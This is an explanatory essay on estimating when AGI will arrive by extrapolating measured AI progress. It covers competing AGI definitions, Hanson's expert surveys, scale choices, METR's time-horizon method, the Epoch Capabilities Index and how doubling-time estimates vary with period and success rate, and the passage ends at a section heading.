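# Estimating when AGI will arrive from a rate of progress that is not well defined

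## How a rate of progress is turned into an arrival date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. A common way to estimate when it will arrive is to measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend until it reaches human level. Drivers estimate their arrival time in the same way, by dividing the distance left by their speed. With 300 kilometres to go at 100 kilometres an hour, a driver needs three hours.

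A driver estimating an arrival time has a fixed unit of distance, a speedometer and a fixed destination. An AI forecaster has to choose the equivalent of each. The first choice is a scale for measuring progress, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate, or the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The second is the period over which to measure the speed, because the last year and the last six years may give different speeds. The third is a curve, meaning an assumption about whether the speed will hold, rise or fall. The fourth is a threshold, the value on the scale that the forecaster will treat as AGI. Each choice can move the date by years, and the choice of curve can move it by centuries.

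People often make these choices quickly. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes most of them in one paragraph. It sets the threshold at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, takes the time horizon as its main scale, and uses an exponential curve. It forecasts a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Much of that range comes from doubt about the curve, which could bend upward if AI speeds up AI research or flatten if computing power runs short.

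### What the date is a date for

"AGI" has several definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the policy research organisation RAND, describes eight. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work" without defining "most". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the machine with one well-educated adult. The bar is much higher in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which requires a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100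 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Although these sound like nearly the same event, researchers in the newest round of the survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of the automation of all occupations by 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Grace and her co-authors found a similar gap in earlier rounds and say they do not know what accounts for it. The date in a claim like "experts expect human-level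 AI by 2042" therefore depends on which question the experts were answering.

Other forecasters predict when a narrower milestone will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two: an automated coder, which can take over the coding in AI development, and a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over all of the research. These milestones are useful to forecast because AI that can improve AI might change the speed of all later progress. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. To predict when it will arrive, a forecaster has to guess how firms and governments will behave as well as what AI will be able to do.

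This last difference explains some apparent disagreements about technology. A company may have a capability for some time before its customers do, and customers may have it for years before it visibly affects the economy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### Equal steps and equal factors

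Suppose a score was 1 a year ago and is 2 today, and the forecaster takes 32 to be human level. The table shows how many years from the start it would take the score to reach each value, under different assumptions about what happens next.

| Score | Equal gain every year | Doubling every year | Each doubling a quarter shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
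| 8 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 3.1 |

The column of equal gains is the motorway sum: 30 points left at one point a year takes 30 more years. The next column shows exponential growth, which is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. Its speed has a convenient summary, the doubling time, here one year, and a constant doubling time is what makes growth exponential. The distance left is then a number of doublings instead of a number of points:

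time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present score)

Going from 2 to 32 is a factor of 16, or four doublings, which take four more years at one doubling per year. The last column shows superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, so only about two years remain.

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same space, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart, equal yearly gains make a line that flattens, and superexponential growth makes one that bends upward. So people who "draw a straight line" through AI progress are often predicting exponential growth in the quantity being measured.

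All the columns share the same year of data, the move from 1 to 2, so the forecaster cannot use it to tell which curve is right. The effect of a mistake about the threshold also depends on the curve. If human level turns out to be 64 instead of 32, the delay is 32 years with equal gains, one year with a constant doubling time, and less than three months in the last column.

### Hanson's question

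The economist Robin Hanson relied only on expert judgement for this calculation in *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he wrote in 2012 and added to until 2017. Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked people with twenty years' experience of an AI subfield what share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He wanted them to judge the field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, since anyone looking back can define areas in which progress was great.

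He informally asked about 15 experts he met at conferences, workshops and private events. Most answered 5 to 10%, which was also his own estimate for the probability-related work he knew best. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning and Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation. Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar gave under 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz did not fit their answers to the question, and both said machines had already reached human level in constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) twenty years before.

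Hanson also asked whether progress was speeding up. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists four respondents who said it was, three who saw no change and two who said it was slowing, with no answer recorded for the rest. Several of those who saw acceleration saw it only in the last few years. Hanson concluded that at past rates human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

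In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Asya Bergal calculated an arrival date from each respondent's estimate of past progress. If AI covered 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years. Subtracting those twenty years, and the eight from 2012 to 2020, leaves 372 years. That was the median of the sample, and it puts human-level AI in 2392. The calculation assumes that AI continues to progress at the average pace people have seen so far, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The second assumption is doubtful because a few subfields might be enough for AGI, or AGI might need subfields that don't exist yet.

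Then AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers, put much the same question to machine-learning researchers in 2016 and got a wildly different answer. The median across 107 usable responses was 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The main difference in design was that Hanson had accepted only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 survey took everyone and asked about progress since they had started. Sorted by experience, its answers imply these waits:

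| Time in the subfield | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 86 |
| At least 20 years (8 people) | 142 |

Newcomers may overrate what they have seen, or most of the progress may have been recent, so that people with short careers saw only the fast part. In the second case, a respondent's years in the field are the measurement period, and the table shows how the date changes with that period. Eight people are too few to determine which explanation is right. Experience also does not explain the whole gap, since even the 2016 veterans' answers gave less than half of Hanson's 372 years. His sample also included subfields, such as analogical reasoning, that were missing from the later one.

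Grace and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023, and the median wait fell to 19 years, close to the 24 years that researchers gave when asked directly about HLMI. The two methods gave very different results in Hanson's day. The experts in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, gave a median date of 2040 when asked directly. Despite the shorter forecasts, Hanson still puts AI at least a century off, perhaps several, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

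### The fraction may not grow in a straight line

All of these figures come from the motorway sum, which ignores acceleration, yet most researchers in the larger surveys reported that progress had sped up. When asked whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time there, 67% chose the second half in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023.

The obvious reply to Hanson is that the fraction completed may itself grow exponentially. Suppose an expert estimates that a field has come 5% of the way in twenty years. At a constant pace, it needs 380 more years. If the fraction doubles every twenty years, it reaches 80% after 80 more years and 100% after about 86. An estimate of 10% instead of 5% would shorten the constant-pace forecast by 200 years but the doubling forecast by only 20. If progress is exponential, then, the experts' exact percentages make little difference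 to the arrival date.

One reason to expect something like this is that the inputs to AI research have been growing exponentially. If the computing power available to researchers rose a thousandfold over the twenty years Hanson asked about, then continuing at "the same rate of progress" for his 372 years, almost nineteen such periods, would mean multiplying computing power by about 10⁵⁶, which physical limits rule out. Either the growth of inputs will stop long before that, and the past pace won't predict the future one, or far less growth will be enough, and the last 90% of the distance will go much faster than the first 10%.

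This is a good argument against 2392, but a weaker one for any particular earlier date. Computing power may not be what holds AI back, and progress can stay steady despite exponentially growing inputs if each step is harder than the one before. Five of the nine people who answered Hanson's question about acceleration had seen none, over two decades of very fast growth in computing. The example's doubling time of twenty years is also an assumption, because a doubling time cannot be calculated from a single percentage. With a ten-year doubling time, the wait falls from 86 years to 43.

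Hendrycks and colleagues measure the fraction more carefully. They split human cognition into ten abilities, test models on each, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and the score would reach 100% in early 2029. If the score instead grew by the same percentage each month, it would reach 100% by the middle of 2027.

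Neither sum deserves much trust, because both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience. A trend drawn through those two scores stays at zero, and the total can't pass 90% without that ability. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the total could mislead, and that a system at 90% with no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia. They also call their equal weights one of many possible configurations.

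*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses the framework to estimate a date by considering what sort of advance each missing ability needs. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will probably supply most of them, but that memory needs a breakthrough. Khoja, a co-author of the framework, estimates a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The 2028 date is close to the straight-line answer, but it depends on a judgement about when a breakthrough will come, which can't be inferred from two test scores.

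The phrase "the current rate of AI progress" therefore has no definite meaning until someone names a scale and a period. It then describes an observed gain, here 30 points on this scale in those 29 months, which others can check by regrading the models. The arrival dates of 2027 and 2029 each depend on a further assumption about how the rate will change, and the two scores fit both assumptions equally well.

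## Progress has no natural unit

The driver's calculation works because every kilometre is the same length. A forecaster who measures AI progress in benchmark points or hours of human work can't assume that each unit represents as much progress as the last, because that depends on the kind of scale.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race, which show who won but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps, so warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as warming from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as distance or temperature in kelvin, has a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful. A forecaster needs at least an interval scale to talk about the speed of progress, and a ratio scale to call one model "twice as capable" as another.

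Forecasters care about ability, and 60 correct answers on a benchmark don't imply twice the ability of 30. If Ann gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and Ben gets 4, Ann is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't call her 50% better. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, uses an example like this to argue that AI measurements are much better at showing which system is more capable than how much more capable it is. If scores correlate even loosely with ability, the higher scorer is probably better, but equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in ability only if the relationship is almost exact.

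Some human abilities meet that standard. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is roughly half as fast as a professional sprinter. Footballing ability has no such unit, although running speed is part of it. Lewis thinks AI capability is more like footballing ability.

### Every rising series is straight on some scale

Suppose the best model's time horizon was 1 hour in year 0, 2 hours in year 1 and 4 hours in year 2, and the threshold is 64 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon grew by one doubling a year. The threshold is six doublings above 1 hour, so a straight line on that scale reaches it in year 6. In plain hours, the horizon grew by 2 hours in the latest year. At that rate, the remaining 60 hours take 30 years, and the horizon reaches the threshold in year 32. The table adds a scale between these two.

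| Scale | Years 0, 1 and 2 | Threshold | Latest step | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1, 2, 4 | 64 | 2 | Year 32 |
| Square root of hours | 1, 1.41, 2 | 8 | 0.59 | Year 12 |
| Doublings | 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 1 | Year 6 |

All three rows use the same data, the same threshold and the same rule, which is to assume that progress continues at its latest speed. They differ only in the scale on which that speed stays constant.

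A forecaster can always find a scale on which a rising series forms a straight line. One way is to score each record-setting model by its release date, though this would be useless for prediction because nobody could know AGI's score without already knowing when it will arrive. On other scales, the same series will curve upward or downward. The claim that AI progress is accelerating therefore has a definite meaning only once the scale is fixed. In the example, progress accelerates when measured in hours and is steady when measured in doublings, and both descriptions are correct.

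The choice of scale does not affect the models or the date on which one of them reaches 64 hours. However, the assumption that the line will stay straight can be wrong. Past data can be evidence against a scale if straight lines on it have predicted badly, but only over the range that the data cover. Countless scales space 1, 2 and 4 hours equally but differ in how they space longer times.

### How METR builds a time horizon

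The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares models that are too far apart for any one ordinary benchmark, since old models score near zero on hard tests and new ones near 100% on easy tests. To do this, it measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people.

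The researchers put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest task takes about 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks that take a minute or more. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

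Each model then tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 100%, to its success rate at different task lengths:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, 33% of the time on tasks twice as long, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, comes close to this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

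In the last step, the researchers plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The logarithmic scale has suited this data well. The horizon grew from at most a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and forecasts that kept adding the latest yearly gain in minutes would have been far too low.

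The "hour" in a time horizon is an hour of work by the particular people METR timed. On a small set of jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR (2026) also estimates that using arithmetic means would have raised average times by about 25%. A convention that multiplies every task length by the same factor changes all the horizons but not the doubling time. An error that affects long tasks differently from short ones could change the doubling time too. Most of the longest tasks in METR's suite have estimated lengths instead of human timings, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025.

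The horizon also depends on the kind of work. When METR used the method on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

### Does the method produce the exponential trend?

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. It estimates horizons from each model's overall success rate and the spread of task lengths, without considering which tasks each model had solved. With β fixed at 0.7 for every model, the horizons still rose exponentially. If the overall score is enough to recover the trend, the more elaborate calculation seems to add very little.

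A METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves give the same result, and showed this by fitting straight lines instead of logistic curves. Another reader used no overall curve, but estimated success at each task length from tasks of similar length and looked for the lengths at which the estimate was compatible with 50%. The uncertainty grew, but the trend hardly changed. The post's author then leaned towards accepting that the logistic curve does not matter.

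The researcher's own explanation was that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that models' raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. The range from one second to 30 hours is a factor of 108,000, or nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of them, so a model that gains six percentage points doubles its horizon. Lewis finds about the same ratio in METR's results.

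The exponential is hard to attribute to METR's choice of tasks, because the horizon depends on that choice much less than the raw score does. Suppose METR added a hundred five-hour tasks of typical difficulty. Raw scores would jump once models could handle five hours of work, but the length at which a given model succeeds half the time would stay about the same. The choice of curve doesn't make the doublings regular either. If models had stopped improving for a year, the horizon would have stopped rising under any of these methods. METR does choose to count progress in doublings of human time, which is a choice between the rows of the table above. One reply to the post points to this choice, rather than the logistic curve, as the likely source of the suspicion that METR created the exponential.

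The logistic fit matters more for the horizon of a single model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares many other curves for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose official 50% horizon was about 12 hours. Reasonable choices varied its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 is a little over half a doubling, so it only modestly changes a date extrapolated from an exponential trend.

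The logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but real models occasionally fail them. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Strictly better results can therefore lower a model's score near the edge of the task suite, so the 50% horizon can even rank models in the wrong order there.

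*How to game the METR plot* also makes a stronger objection, that there are too few tasks. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four, and those failures lowered its horizon to 59 minutes. One or two more successes could have raised it substantially.

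### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which works out how capable the models are and how hard the benchmarks are from the benchmark scores alone. It assumes that each score follows this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is the logistic curve, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%.

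The researchers' only data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have been tested on both sets of benchmarks, just as two chess players who have never met can be compared through shared opponents.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. The predicted scores stay the same if 5 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty is doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those numbers don't show that GPT-5 is 15% better. Epoch AI does treat the intervals as meaningful, though, and says that in theory a gain of 10 points should be equally "impressive"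 anywhere on the scale.

Anthropic's own version, the AECI, uses the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but the internal and public data have too few links for AECI and ECI scores to be directly comparable. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic first set the 130 reference point on the wrong one of two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet and corrected it in a later release.

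### Five points to a doubling

The ECI formula and METR's are nearly the same, but METR's uses the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. If the ECI gains the same number of points each year, and each point multiplies the horizon by the same factor, a chart of the ECI shows steady progress while a chart of horizons in hours shows exponential growth, even though the trend is the same.

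When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that METR's horizon doubles with roughly every five ECI points. The estimates in Ho and colleagues give a similar figure. In their formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of raw capability, and the 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.84 units, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points. Epoch AI does not say whether it means the 50% or the 80% horizon, but the two doubled at almost exactly the same pace in METR's original data, so five points is a reasonable figure for the 80% horizon too.

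Going from a horizon of 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That is 19 ECI points if each doubling corresponds to five points, or 17 if it corresponds to 4.5.

This conversion describes a correlation among past models, and individual models can deviate from it substantially. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They also found that Claude models tended to score higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that used images, than their general capability predicted. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a model that is unusually good at coding may have a longer horizon than its ECI suggests.

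The conversion is also hard to check for the models that matter most to a forecast. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted horizons to AECI scores read off a chart, and the fit for the 50% horizon was almost perfect. The paper predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's longest task takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16, so METR could test only the 80% prediction.

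### Does capability have a good y-axis?

Lewis thinks none of these scales measures capability itself. He argues against the time horizon by comparing Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, with Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, it would have increased more between those two releases than from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Any exponential gives results like this, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it, and the horizon more than doubled between these releases.

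He suggests that the exponential arises because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A maths student, for example, might need weeks for a problem that a more advanced student solves in hours. If so, equal steps in ability correspond to equal multiples of time, and the logarithm of the horizon is closer to a measure of ability than the horizon itself. A METR researcher who replied to *How to game the METR plot* made a similar point using everyday tasks. Buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, time grows exponentially with complexity.

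Taking the logarithm of the horizon brings it close to the ECI, but Lewis also doubts the ECI's intervals. They depend on the assumption of a logistic curve, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. They also don't match people's impressions very well. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more than 1.5 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the gain harder to notice, or that thin data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks the intervals never measured impressiveness.

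His more serious worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers design benchmarks to tell current models apart, and since 2024 many new ones have tested the multi-step reasoning that newer models are trained for. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. This could account for some of the 2024 speed-up in the ECI, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates at 90%. METR's suite similarly combines tasks that take seconds with longer ones, and scores start rising faster at about the point where models move from the first kind to the second. Changes in the tests might then have caused the speed-ups on both scales, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that progress accelerated.

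One way to test this would be to refit the ECI with a different link function, the curve that turns capability into a score, and check whether the speed-up remains. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which fitted the scores equally well, but they did not report whether the speed-up remained. It probably would, because a new curve for every benchmark changes the gaps between particular models more than it changes the broad trend. If the speed-up disappeared, that would be strong evidence against a real acceleration.

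Survival would prove much less, because both versions assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis disputes this. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. A more demanding test would let the shape differ between benchmarks, or would score each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis admits that his evidence is far from conclusive, since steeper benchmarks are also compatible with a real speed-up that the ECI measured correctly.

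His argument is a good reason to distrust statements about capability in general, such as that it doubled last year or that AI is halfway to human level. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that the 80% horizon will reach 64 hours in a certain year. That forecast only needs the horizon to keep rising in the way the forecaster assumed, even if the horizon isn't proportional to capability. Lewis accepts this kind of extrapolation, but he points out that its link to anything people care about then depends entirely on the threshold. Someone still has to show that a model with a 64-hour horizon would be AGI, and data about the trend can't show that.

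Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option, since money has a clear unit and people already know why they care about it. But a trend measured in a clear unit won't necessarily continue. One reader replied that extending the growth of Anthropic's revenue implies the company will earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

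## The measured doubling time depends on the period and the method

A forecaster who measures progress by METR's time horizon still has to estimate how fast it is growing, and METR's own data support more than one estimate. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, called the new version Time Horizon 1.1, and fitted the doubling time of the 50% horizon from three different starting years. The last two columns of the table convert each doubling time into growth per year and into the time the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, a working month.

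| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | about 665 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | about 440 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | about 300 days |

Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours is a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. If the best model had a horizon of exactly 16 hours at the start of May 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in February 2027 at the fastest rate, July 2027 at the middle rate and February 2028 at the slowest. METR's interval for the doubling time at the middle rate is 107 to 161 days, so the increase would take between 362 and 545 days. METR gives no interval for the rate since 2024, where one would be most useful.

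All three dates are earlier than METR's original forecast. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. The long-run rate has hardly changed since then, but the newest models are above the old trend line. At 196.5 days per doubling, it takes 7.4 doublings, or until early 2029, to reach a working month from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in early 2025. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026 brings that date forward by a year. A forecaster therefore also has to decide whether to start from the trend line or from the latest model.

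Newer data have changed these rates very little. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* tracks the results file behind METR's chart, which by September 2026 covered 26 models released up to April. It gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. METR published an updated chart in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The article also says METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that is the rate since 2023. The original paper's figure was seven months. People often quote a doubling time without its period, which in this case nearly halves the number.

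### Recent rates are noisy and precise rates are old

An error in one model's horizon distorts the measured doubling time much more over a short period than over a long one. Suppose horizons really double every six months, and METR overestimates the newest model's horizon by a factor of two. Over one year, METR would measure three doublings instead of two, giving a doubling time of four months. Over six years, it would measure 13 doublings instead of 12, giving a doubling time of about five and a half months.

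A short period also contains fewer models, so errors are less likely to cancel out. If releases are evenly spaced and equally noisy, halving the period makes the fitted slope about 2.8 times as uncertain. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's first estimate of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The chart shows a trend over several years but can't reliably show what happened within a single year.

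An estimate over the long period may describe a pace that no longer holds, and it relies on measurements of very old models. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the 196.5-day figure combines old measurements with new ones. The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that GPT-3 was no longer available even for the original tests, so METR tested a substitute and gave it GPT-3's release date. For GPT-2, METR had to fill in many results as zero.

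Even a real change in the measured rate might not reflect a change in the pace of AI research. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

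The best models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 was at the start of it, with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 was past it by December 2024, with one of about 40 minutes. Both of METR's faster rates cover at least part of that period, so they probably overstate how much the underlying progress sped up. But the easy stretch can't fully explain the faster rates, because the models of 2025 were mostly beyond it, and *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three months for them alone.

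The post still doesn't recommend extending that rate indefinitely. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps back to a doubling every seven months. The fast rate in 2025 is compatible with that forecast, because it doesn't by itself show how long the pace will last.

### Which success rate to use

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. To reach 80% on tasks of that length, a model has to become more consistent and also learn to do tasks that it currently always fails.

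Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at a similar pace. If the two grow at the same rate, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays every milestone by 2.3 doublings, or about 205 days at the fastest rate in the table and 455 at the slowest.

The 50% and 80% series have since diverged. METR's analysis of its modelling choices implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 was close to the existing trend on the 80% chart, although its 50% horizon had caused great excitement. One thought the 80% series had been growing more slowly since OpenAI's 2025 model o3. Another suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

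METR's analysis at least partly supports the second suspicion. The failures on very short tasks that inflate Opus 4.6's 50% horizon also lower its 80% horizon. Errors in the estimated task lengths have the same effect on the strongest models. But the 80% horizon isn't an independent check. METR warns that both horizons come from a curve with only two parameters, so better results on long, difficult tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

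Much stricter success criteria are impractical. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2% of the suite were, even a perfect model would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed success rate with human performance. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so the new horizon is the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but was more reliable than those people up to 4.5 hours. The new horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. An exponential trend would reach a working month in December 2026 on the new measure and in November 2030 on the old one.

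The reason for the huge difference lies in how the two success curves cross. Write the chance of success for both humans and models as σ(a − b × log t), where σ is the logistic function, t is the task's length in minutes, a is set by success on one-minute tasks and b is how quickly success falls with length. The curves cross where

log t = (a of the model − a of humans) ÷ (b of the model − b of humans)

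Models already had the higher a, and their b was falling towards the human value. Halving the gap in b doubles log t at the crossing point, which would lengthen a 16-minute horizon to 256 minutes. When the gap closes, the horizon becomes infinite.

Human reliability is a sensible standard for "human level", but the human data are weak. METR has played them down because the people it hired had little incentive to finish long tasks. The curve fitted to their results gives a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task and 3% on a month-long one, and the second figure is extrapolated far beyond any task they attempted. On this measure, a model could have a month-long horizon while failing 97% of month-long tasks. The measure is also undefined once the model's curve is as flat as the human one, and an addendum to the post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively reached that point. The 1.9-month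 figure shows how much the criterion matters, but it is a poor basis for estimating when AI could finish a month of work.

### New tasks, record-setting models and a corrected mistake

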